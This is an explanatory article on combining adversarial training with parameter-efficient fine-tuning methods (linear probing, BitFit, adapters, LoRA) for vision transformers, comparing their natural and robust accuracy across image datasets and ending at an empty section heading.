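# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and adversarial robustness

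## What is adversarial training, and why is it done by fine-tuning?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more resistant to inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail. During training, an attack algorithm changes each input slightly to increase the model's error, and the model learns from the changed input and the correct label. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) techniques adapt a large, already trained model to a new task by training a small subset of its parameters, or small added modules, and leaving the rest fixed. Several research groups, working mostly on image classifiers, have combined the two because adversarial training takes a lot of computation and PEFT takes comparatively little.

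### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An image classifier takes an image x, computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified x as another valid image that is within a distance ε of x and is misclassified. The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, known as the ℓ∞ norm, and ε is called the perturbation budget. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and much of the literature gives ε in those units, so ε = 8 means that no value may change by more than 8/255 of the full range. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) gives 4 and 8 as the typical budgets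 for image datasets.

Small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, and the weights have average size m, the score rises by ε·m·n. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score rises by about 0.96, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size has hardly any effect, because its contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply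 to them.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly from this. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the model with parameters θ does worse on image x with true label y. The attack computes the input gradient ∇ₓL, which gives for every pixel value the direction that raises the loss, and takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Only the image changes, while the parameters stay fixed. This single step is the worst possible perturbation within the budget for a linear model, but only an approximation of it for a deep network, because the gradient at x may point the wrong way a short distance from x.

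Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects its course as it goes. It takes K smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient before each one, and pulls the image back whenever it has left the permitted region:

xᵗ⁺¹ = P( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here P is the projection, which for the ℓ∞ norm clips each value to the allowed interval. If a pixel's original value is 100 and ε = 8, the interval runs from 92 to 108. A step of 2 from 107 would reach 109, so the projection sets it to 108. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. The number in a name like PGD-7 or PGD-20 is the number of steps.

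The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the budget, so how close PGD comes to the worst case has to be tested by experiment. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks of nearly the same height. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD, but later tests found models on which PGD fails.

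### The training problem

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula, which later work has largely adopted:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The E is the average over the data. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation δ, within the budget, that raises the current model's loss most. The minimum outside is the trainer's problem of choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, each training step draws a small batch of images and, in the inner loop, runs PGD on each image with the parameters held fixed. The outer loop then computes the weight gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, at the altered images and updates the parameters once. The next batch needs a fresh attack because the model has changed.

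Adversarial training updates θ on the altered images as if they were ordinary data, even though the worst perturbation itself depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this by showing that, for smooth functions, the gradient taken at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the outer loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this, and defended the method by observing that the adversarial loss still fell steadily in training.

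The inner loop also makes adversarial training computationally demanding. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that training with PGD-K takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. FGSM would take far less, but training with it from scratch can end in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks.

Training on random noise instead of adversarial examples did little to reduce errors on attacks when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Without either kind of training, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%, while training on two kinds of random noise left it at 86.2% and 90.4%.

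### Counting natural and robust accuracy

Natural accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a specified attack has altered the images within a specified budget.

Suppose a model classifies nine of ten test images correctly, so its natural accuracy is 90%. PGD-20 with ε = 8 then finds adversarial examples for four of those nine. The model still classifies five of the ten images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 50%. The image it got wrong before the attack also counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy. Suppose a second, quite different attack also breaks four of the nine, including three that PGD had broken. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they break five images, so the worst-case robust accuracy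 is 40%.

A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, exists to tighten this bound in a uniform way. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss;
- the same algorithm with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine specific wrong classes;
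- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

The second loss is included because cross-entropy can fail when a model is extremely confident. Its gradient shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stalls even though adversarial examples lie close by. One defence from 2020 correctly classified 89.48% of CIFAR-10 test images under the cross-entropy attack and none under the attack using the second loss. Croce and Hein ran the whole set of attacks on 49 published models without random components and measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper reported for all but one of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points.

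AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by it and shows natural and robust accuracy side by side. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of the accuracy lost in gaining robustness, draws on 98 of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also measures robustness with AutoAttack, and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings and the variety of its attacks. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Many papers still report only PGD-10 or PGD-20, and their robust accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high.

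### Why robustness usually costs accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 95.2% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Adversarial training at ε = 8 lowered natural accuracy to 87.3% but gave 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20. A similar network that Shafahi and colleagues trained on unaltered images had 95.01% natural accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The loss of natural accuracy is therefore worth accepting only if attacks are a concern.

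Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the conflict between accuracy and robustness can come from the data. In their constructed example, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and is hard to alter, while many others are each only weakly informative. Together, the weak features predict the label almost perfectly, but a small shift in every one of them reverses that prediction. Any classifier with 99% natural accuracy on this data has at most 19% robust accuracy, and more data does not help. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real images also contain patterns that predict the label well but that an imperceptible change can flip. They call these patterns non-robust features. On their account, adversarial training in effect forbids the model to use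 them.

The evidence for this second claim comes from an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images until a standard model misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. But a new model trained on it did well on the original, correctly labelled test images, so the tiny perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. Researchers disagree about whether to call them features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which a feature has to be useful in more than one paradigm of learning. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues concerns an artificial distribution, so it doesn't establish how much of the loss of accuracy on photographs is unavoidable. Although adversarial training usually lowers natural accuracy, they also found that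 it can raise it when training images are scarce, most clearly on MNIST.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Most image classifiers today start from a pretrained network rather than from random parameters. Pretraining means training the network on a large general collection of images, typically ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. The network's backbone, which holds nearly all the parameters, turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and its head, a single linear layer at the end, turns the features into class scores. To adapt the network to CIFAR-10, a user replaces the head with a new one that has ten outputs and continues training on the CIFAR-10 images, which is called fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, and adversarial fine-tuning uses adversarial examples.

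Pretraining can itself be adversarial. A robust pretrained model is one pretrained with adversarial examples, whereas a standard pretrained model saw only ordinary images. Small perturbations change the features computed by a robust model's backbone comparatively little, while a standard backbone may use any feature that predicts the label, however easily perturbations change it. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that robust ImageNet models, though less accurate on ImageNet itself, were often better starting points even for ordinary tasks with no attacker.

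The case for fine-tuning is even stronger for robustness. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) compared 100 epochs (passes over the training set) of adversarial training from scratch with 5 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning after adversarial pretraining on a shrunken ImageNet. Both methods reached about 87% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, but robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 45.8% from scratch and 57.4% with fine-tuning.

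Networks trained from scratch can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 45.8% on the test images, which suggests that 50,000 images are too few to learn robustness that generalises. Pretraining supplies more images, which may explain the gain, and these images need not show the same things as those in the new task. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, robust accuracy in a smaller network fell by only 1.04 points. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) also reports that starting from a robust source model gave better results on every metric when the new task had very few images per class.

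The five epochs don't include pretraining. Fine-tuning saves work overall only if one robust model serves many tasks or someone else has already pretrained it. This is often the case; Zhao and Bagchi, for instance, downloaded their robust models from a public collection. According to them, the fine-tuning must still be adversarial for the model to be highly robust on the new task. Full adversarial fine-tuning of a large network updates every parameter and stores gradients and optimiser data for all of them. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) say in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* that researchers brought PEFT into adversarial training because of this memory burden.

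Researchers hope that parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains far fewer parameters, will reduce the resources adversarial training needs without losing robustness. Linear probing trains only the head, BitFit trains the bias terms, adapters add small trainable layers, and LoRA trains low-rank additions to the weight matrices. The hope is reasonable if the backbone is already robust, since smaller changes should preserve more of that robustness. An older finding gives indirect reason for doubt. Mądry and colleagues observed that robust classification requires much larger networks than ordinary classification, and that small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class. Their result concerns the size of the whole network, whereas PEFT keeps the whole network and limits how far training can move it.

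## Which parameters do linear probing, BitFit, adapters and LoRA train?

Linear probing, BitFit, adapters and LoRA all leave the large weight matrices of a pretrained network fixed and train a much smaller set of parameters. BitFit, adapters and LoRA come from language processing, where their inventors wanted to avoid storing a complete model for every task. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculate the saving for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need about 35 terabytes, while one shared copy with a hundred sets of LoRA parameters would need about 354 gigabytes.

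All four methods train the new head. BitFit also trains parameters that the network already has, while adapters and LoRA insert new parameters and train those. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for these methods, uses "adapter" for the whole family. In work on robustness, the word usually means one particular kind of module, and it has that meaning here.

### The network that the methods adapt

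Many robustness experiments with these methods use the Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. ViT cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It processes these together with an extra vector, the class token, and the head predicts the image's class from the class token's final value. In the common version ViT-B/16, each patch is 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches, and every vector has 768 entries.

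The vectors pass through 12 blocks of identical design. Each block starts with self-attention, where three 768 × 768 matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn every vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one patch's query and another patch's key determines how much of the second patch's value flows to the first. A fourth matrix, W_O, transforms the result. A two-layer network, the MLP, then processes each vector separately, widening it to 3,072 entries and narrowing it back to 768.

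Each of these linear layers computes Wx + b, where W is a weight matrix and b a bias vector. The block also contains two LayerNorm steps, which standardise a vector and then apply a learned scale and bias. Attention and the MLP each add their output to their input, which is called a residual connection.

### Linear probing

Linear probing trains only the weights W and bias b of the last layer, which computes the class probabilities as softmax(Wh + b). Here h is the list of features from the frozen backbone, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

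The term "linear probing" comes from a diagnostic technique. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of a network and measured how well it could predict the class from that layer's features. The probes never influenced the network. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The deepest features are thus the easiest for a linear classifier to use, which is why transfer learning puts the new head on them.

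As Alain and Bengio point out, fitting a linear classifier to fixed features is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The finished model needs no extra computation because the new head replaces the old one. But linear probing can't alter the features, so if a small change to the image moves h a long way, the head can give less weight to the affected entries of h but can't make them more stable.

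### BitFit

BitFit, short for bias-term fine-tuning, trains the bias vector b in every layer of the form Wx + b and freezes the weight matrix W. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg developed it for the language model BERT in *BitFit* (2021). They also trained the LayerNorm biases, but not the LayerNorm scales. They cite earlier work that adapted vision models in a similar way.

Changing a bias shifts the output of its layer by the same vector for every input. The effect on the whole network still depends on the input, because the shifted values then pass through nonlinear steps. After training, the new biases replace the old ones, so the network has the same size and speed as before.

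Such small shifts worked well on ordinary text tasks. Using the smaller BERT model on a standard collection of language tasks, Ben-Zaken and colleagues measured an average score of 82.4 for BitFit, compared with 82.3 for full fine-tuning and 62.1 with the pretrained model frozen. Training an equally large random selection of parameters gave only 78.5, so the choice of parameters mattered as well as their number. They took the result as support for the idea that fine-tuning mainly exposes abilities the model already has. On a question-answering task, however, full fine-tuning overtook BitFit as the training set grew.

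The biases on the attention keys contribute nothing, and Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that they did not change at all during training. A key bias b adds the same amount, q·b, to the match between a query q and every key. Attention then normalises the matches so that only their differences count, which cancels the added amount. ViT-B has 9,216 key biases, about 9% of all its biases.

### Adapters

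An adapter is a small network inside the large one. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, gave it a bottleneck shape. It maps a vector h of length d to a shorter one of length m, applies a nonlinear function σ, maps the result back to length d and adds it to h:

h′ = h + U · σ(Dh + b₁) + b₂

The matrix D has m rows and d columns, U has d rows and m columns, and the two biases have m and d entries, so one adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. The h at the front is a residual connection, so an adapter whose matrices and biases start close to zero passes h on almost unchanged. Training then begins from a network that behaves like the pretrained one. Houlsby and colleagues observed that training could fail if the initial network behaved too differently from the pretrained one.

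The original design has two adapters in each block, one after attention and one after the MLP, and also trains the LayerNorm parameters. Later versions are often smaller. The survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024) reports that Pfeiffer and colleagues found a single adapter after the MLP does as well as two. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2024), the most direct comparison of these methods in adversarial training, also uses one adapter per block, after the MLP. Its reduction factor is 8, which gives m = 96 for d = 768.

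Adapters remain in the network after training because of the nonlinearity σ. Without it, an adapter would multiply its input by the matrix I + UD and add a constant, which could be folded into a neighbouring linear layer. Hu and colleagues measured how much adapters slow down GPT-2 medium, a language model. For a single input of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), two adapters per block raised the time of a forward pass from 19.8 to 25.8 milliseconds, or 30%. With 32 inputs of 512 tokens at once, the increase was only 3%. Adapters do little arithmetic, but each can run only after the layer before it finishes, and this delay matters most when the hardware has little other work to do in parallel.

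### LoRA

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds a trainable correction next to it:

h = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number that the user chooses. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, but A and B together have only r(d + k) parameters. For a 768 × 768 attention matrix in ViT-B and r = 16, that is 24,576 parameters instead of 589,824.

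The drawback is that A reduces the input to r numbers, and the correction depends on nothing else about the input. With r = 16, at most 16 of 768 directions can affect it. Hu and colleagues conjectured that this is enough because the weight changes in fine-tuning have low rank, and for GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could suffice. They tested this on ordinary language tasks, which doesn't establish whether the changes needed for robustness also have low rank.

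The constant α sets the size of the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when r changes. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the correction is zero at first and the network computes exactly what the pretrained one did. Both matrices can't start at zero. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradients for the two matrices are

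∂L/∂B = (α/r) · g(Ax)ᵀ and ∂L/∂A = (α/r) · Bᵀgxᵀ

The gradient of each LoRA matrix, A or B, has the other as a factor, so if both are zero, neither ever changes. The supplement to *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* nevertheless describes a variant in which both start at zero. LoRA could not learn anything in that variant as described, so the description probably leaves something out.

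After training, the user can compute W₀ + (α/r)BA once and store it in place of W₀. The merged network has the same size and speed as the original, and subtracting the correction restores the pretrained weights. Merging requires the correction to be linear in x. LNLoRA, a robustness variant from *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), cannot be merged this way because it applies a LayerNorm to x first.

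Comparisons often include a fifth method, introduced in *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022). This method freezes the backbone and feeds extra trainable vectors, called prompts, alongside the patches into the first block or every block.

### Counting the parameters of ViT-B

Hua and colleagues adapt ViT-B/16 to Caltech256, a collection of photographs. Their training set has 14,649 images at 57 per class, which gives 257 classes. The table compares how many parameters each method trains in this example, using their settings for adapters (one per block, with m = 96) and LoRA (rank 16 on the query and value matrices).

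| Method | Parameters besides the head | Total with head | Share of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | none | 197,633 | 0.23% |
| BitFit | 12 × 8,448 + 1,536 = 102,912 | 300,545 | 0.35% |
| LoRA | 12 × 2 × 24,576 = 589,824 | 787,457 | 0.92% |
| Adapters | 12 × 148,320 = 1,779,840 | 1,977,473 | 2.30% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85,798,656 | 85,996,289 | 100% |

The head has 768 × 257 weights and 257 biases. Each block has 8,448 biases: 3,072 in attention, 3,840 in the MLP and 1,536 in the two LayerNorms. The remaining 1,536 biases are in the layer that turns patches into vectors and the last LayerNorm before the head. One adapter has 2 × 96 × 768 + 768 + 96 = 148,320 parameters.

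Each block of the full model has 7,087,872 parameters, so the 12 blocks have 85,054,464. The patch layer, the class token, the vectors that mark each patch's position and the last LayerNorm add 744,192. The total is 85,798,656, which agrees with the 86 million that *Visual Prompt Tuning* gives for this network. Hua and colleagues rank the methods by trainable parameters in the same order, and place visual prompt tuning between BitFit and linear probing. Their ten prompts per block have 92,160 parameters in total, slightly fewer than the biases.

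The percentage of trainable parameters is hard to interpret without the number of classes, because the size of the head depends on it. With 257 classes, the head makes up about two thirds of the parameters BitFit trains. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the head has only 7,690 parameters, and linear probing trains less than 0.01% of the network.

### Different set-ups under the name LoRA

LoRA can in principle be applied to any weight matrix, and researchers have chosen different ones. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and left the MLP frozen. Hua and colleagues applied LoRA to the query and value matrices at rank 16, with α = 16, so the factor α/r is 1. Zhao and Bagchi describe it as applying to queries, keys and values. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted all four attention matrices. They fine-tuned on ordinary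 images and used attacks only for testing. Yuan and colleagues describe standard LoRA as covering queries, keys, values and both MLP layers.

Wang and colleagues use a much larger LoRA set-up than Hua and colleagues, with rank 32 and a reported 4.7 million trainable parameters for ViT-B. Applying rank 32 to the query, key and value matrices and both MLP layers gives 4,718,592 parameters, which matches the reported figure and is exactly eight times the 589,824 in the table. Doubling the rank accounts for a factor of two, and the additional matrices for a factor of four. Other placements that cover most of the linear layers can give the same number, so the count is not enough to identify which matrices they adapted. For ViT-S, which is half as wide, the same settings would give about 2.4 million parameters, but Wang and colleagues list 1.1 million, so the two models probably had different LoRA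 settings.

These differences make it hard to generalize about LoRA. Wang and colleagues train eight times as many LoRA parameters as Hua and colleagues, but they start only from standard pretrained models, while Hua and colleagues also test robust ones. Any difference in their LoRA results could come from the starting model, the rank or the placement.

Despite its name, AutoLoRa is not a parameter-efficient method for adversarial fine-tuning. It contains a LoRA branch, but as Zhao and Bagchi describe it, this branch learns from ordinary images while adversarial fine-tuning updates the backbone.

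### The trainable part in the min-max objective

Adversarial fine-tuning with any of these methods solves the problem that Mądry and colleagues formulated, but with fewer parameters free to change. Let τ stand for the trainable parameters and φ for the frozen ones. The objective, as Hua and colleagues state it, is then

min over τ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(φ, τ, x + δ, y) ]

Linear probing trains only the head (τ) and freezes the whole backbone (φ). BitFit also trains the backbone's biases, so they move from φ to τ. Adapters and LoRA freeze the whole original backbone and train the new modules and the head. Full fine-tuning trains every parameter, so φ is empty.

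The minimization is over τ alone, but the loss being maximized depends on both φ and τ, so Hua and colleagues attack the whole adapted model, including the pretrained network and its current modules and head. For each batch, they use PGD-7 with ε = 8 and a step size of 2 to search for perturbations that raise this model's loss. They then update only τ, using the weight gradient at the perturbed images. In a LoRA layer, for example, the attack gradient passes through W₀ + (α/r)BA, the matrix that the finished model will use, but the update changes only A and B.

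Before training starts, LoRA with B = 0, BitFit and linear probing compute exactly what the pretrained backbone does, and an adapter initialized near zero does so approximately. With the same head and the same random starting points, PGD would therefore find practically the same perturbations for all four methods. Visual prompt tuning is different because even all-zero prompts take a share of the attention and so change the output, as the supplement to *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* explains.

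Linear probing is, in theory, still a convex problem under adversarial training. For any fixed perturbation, the loss is a convex function of the head's parameters, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. If the attack always found the true maximum, adversarial linear probing would have no poor local minima. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so training in practice doesn't have this guarantee.

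Full fine-tuning can set the same weights and biases as linear probing, BitFit or merged LoRA, so its lowest possible adversarial loss on the training images is at least as low as theirs. This argument does not cover adapters, which add layers that the original network does not have. If BitFit or LoRA is more robust on test images, either full fine-tuning failed to find its best solution or its solution carried over less well to new images.

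## How accurate and how robust are the methods when the starting model is already robust?

When the starting model is already robust, adapters and BitFit are usually about as robust on test images as full fine-tuning, and on some datasets they are much more robust. Linear probing ranges from one of the best methods to by far the worst, depending on the dataset. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, one by Zhao and Bagchi and one by Hua and colleagues. Both teams fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 and a Swin-B from the same public collection, ARES 2.0, using PGD-7, and tested them with PGD-10, so differences in pretraining are unlikely to explain their disagreements.

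Swin-B is a transformer of about the same size as ViT-B that computes attention within small windows of the image and shifts the windows between layers. Both networks had learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes from adversarial examples with ε = 4, half the budget of most of the tests below. The pretraining attack took only three steps per image, according to the supplement by Hua and colleagues.

### Results on five datasets

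Zhao and Bagchi compared full fine-tuning, linear probing, BitFit and adapters on Caltech256, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) and Oxford Flowers102 (102 kinds of flower). They resized all images to 224 × 224 pixels and trained for 40 epochs on Caltech256 and Dogs and for 20 on the others, except that the Swin adapters needed 40 epochs on Flowers at ε = 8. They suspect that completely new layers need more data than the 2,040 training images in Flowers.

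The table gives natural / robust accuracy in percent for Swin-B at ε = 8. The last row is the unweighted average of the five datasets.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | BitFit | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 76.33 / 50.24 | 85.76 / 53.43 | 83.53 / 57.42 | 83.18 / 57.78 |
| Dogs | 65.28 / 24.48 | 88.02 / 34.15 | 86.19 / 37.18 | 84.95 / 36.77 |
| Flowers | 80.06 / 48.43 | 80.66 / 41.63 | 84.11 / 49.70 | 82.96 / 49.85 |
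| CIFAR-10 | 91.51 / 60.08 | 85.51 / 35.19 | 89.96 / 52.71 | 92.07 / 58.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.35 / 36.17 | 68.15 / 24.75 | 72.33 / 35.28 | 75.09 / 36.90 |
| Average | 77.1 / 43.9 | 81.6 / 37.8 | 83.2 / 46.5 | 83.7 / 48.0 |

Adapters have the highest average accuracy and robustness, but no method is best on every dataset. Full fine-tuning is the most robust on CIFAR-10, BitFit on Dogs, and adapters on the other three datasets. Linear probing's robust accuracy is almost 10 points higher than full fine-tuning's on Dogs but 25 points lower on CIFAR-10. Adapters and BitFit are within half a point of each other on Caltech256, Dogs and Flowers, so their order on those datasets means little.

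The ranking by natural accuracy is different. Linear probing classifies unaltered images from Caltech256 and Dogs better than any other method, even though BitFit and adapters are more robust on both. Full fine-tuning has the lowest natural accuracy on Caltech256, Dogs and Flowers, and it is also less robust than BitFit and adapters on all three.

With ViT-B/16, BitFit loses the advantage over full fine-tuning that it has with Swin. The average robust accuracies are 42.4% for full fine-tuning, 33.4% for linear probing, 42.2% for BitFit and 44.1% for adapters. The advantage of adapters over full fine-tuning shrinks from 4.2 points with Swin to 1.7 with ViT. Full fine-tuning is the most robust method on Flowers (49.83%) and CIFAR-10 (59.42%).

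For ε = 4, Zhao and Bagchi trained and tested only Swin. BitFit and adapters average 69.0% and 69.6% robust accuracy, compared with 62.1% for full fine-tuning. Linear probing averages 61.9%, almost as much as full fine-tuning, mainly because of its result on Dogs. It is the most robust method on that dataset at this budget, with 68.96% against 39.28% for full fine-tuning. BitFit becomes the most robust method on Flowers, while full fine-tuning remains the most robust on CIFAR-10 and adapters on Caltech256 and CIFAR-100.

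The pretraining budget probably accounts for part of this change. The pretrained features resist perturbations of up to ε = 4 fairly well, because pretraining used perturbations of that size. At ε = 8 the features have to become more robust, and linear probing can't change them. Hua and colleagues offer the same explanation for their results on Dogs.

They also looked for a way to predict where linear probing would do well. For each dataset, they trained models on ordinary images with both methods and measured the difference in accuracy between linear probing and full fine-tuning, as a percentage of full fine-tuning's accuracy. Then they measured the same relative difference in robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning. On Dogs, for example, their Swin models had 45.45% robust accuracy with linear probing and 24.79% with full fine-tuning, a relative difference of +83%. On CIFAR-10 it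 was −37%. The two relative differences had a correlation of 0.896, so linear probing tends to give robust models where the pretrained features already suit the new task.

The evidence for that correlation is weaker than the number of data points suggests. Hua and colleagues trained 51 models with various settings and paired every linear-probing run on a dataset with every full fine-tuning run on it. For CIFAR-10, five runs of one kind and six of the other gave 30 points. The points aren't independent because they reuse the same models, and there are only five datasets. The rule is plausible, but it needs to be tested on new datasets.

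### Stanford Dogs overlaps with the pretraining data

Full fine-tuning does worst on Stanford Dogs, which is also the dataset closest to the pretraining data. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues downloaded its images from ImageNet (*Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*). ImageNet has more classes than the 1,000 used in pretraining, so this alone doesn't prove an overlap. But *Pelee* (2018), a paper on object detection for mobile devices, uses identifiers to match all 120 breeds to classes among those 1,000, where they have 150,466 training images.

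The robust pretrained models had therefore already learned to tell these breeds apart under attack, from about 1,250 images per breed, while the Stanford Dogs training set has only 100. Some of the dataset's 8,580 test images may also have been in the pretraining set. *Towards Fine-grained Visual Representations by Combining Contrastive Learning with Image Reconstruction* (2021) cites the same overlap to explain why an ImageNet-pretrained network did well on Stanford Dogs.

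CIFAR has much less of this problem. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) used an automatic detector to find test images that were also in the ImageNet training set. It found 137 in CIFAR-10 and 229 in CIFAR-100, out of 10,000 test images each. Removing the duplicates changed the best model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 98.04% to 98.02%. These counts cover only individual images, and CIFAR-10 also shares broad categories with ImageNet, such as dogs and cars.

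This overlap favours methods that leave the features unchanged. Full fine-tuning can overwrite what the network learned from 150,466 dog photographs while it trains on 12,000. Its natural accuracy was 65.28%, compared with 88.02% for linear probing, which suggests that this happened. This loss isn't inevitable. Hua and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning on Dogs from 24.79% to 45.57% by starting from an already trained head instead of a random one.

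The Dogs dataset has a large effect on the averages. Without it, Zhao and Bagchi's Swin averages at ε = 8 are 48.7% for full fine-tuning, 48.8% for BitFit and 50.9% for adapters. BitFit's advantage over full fine-tuning almost disappears, and that of adapters falls from 4.2 to 2.1 points. With ViT, adapters are only 0.7 points ahead of full fine-tuning, and BitFit is 2.1 points behind it. The Dogs result is still useful for tasks that resemble the pretraining data, but it is weak evidence about other tasks.

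### LoRA

Zhao and Bagchi did not test LoRA, so the evidence on it comes from Hua and colleagues. In their experiments with ViT on CIFAR-10, LoRA reached 90.03% natural and 56.28% robust accuracy, compared with 89.32% and 51.62% for full fine-tuning. Visual prompt tuning had the second-highest robust accuracy, at 54.25%, and BitFit and adapters each had about 53%.

But Hua and colleagues' full fine-tuning baseline is weak. Zhao and Bagchi fully fine-tuned a ViT from the same collection on the same dataset, at the same budget, and got 90.89% natural and 59.42% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy is 7.8 points higher than Hua and colleagues got with full fine-tuning, and 3.1 points higher than they got with LoRA. So Hua and colleagues' ViT results don't establish that LoRA is better than well-tuned full fine-tuning.

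With Swin, the two teams' figures for full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 are only a point apart. LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning here, with 90.02% natural and 56.88% robust accuracy against 93.02% and 59.12%. Hua and colleagues tested Swin on five datasets, four of which the other study also used. The fifth was CUB200, a set of images of 200 bird species. LoRA was more robust than full fine-tuning on Caltech256 and Dogs and less robust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB200.

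Across all five datasets, the average robust accuracy was 42.2% for LoRA, 42.4% for adapters, 43.7% for BitFit, 43.1% for visual prompt tuning, 37.4% for linear probing and 40.0% for full fine-tuning. Dogs again accounts for most of full fine-tuning's shortfall. Without it, full fine-tuning averages 43.9%, about the same as BitFit (44.0%) and ahead of LoRA (42.9%) and adapters (42.5%). LoRA is therefore roughly comparable to full fine-tuning in these experiments. Wang and colleagues describe a more persistent gap between the two, but they start from standard pretrained models.

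### Is linear probing the best method on Caltech256?

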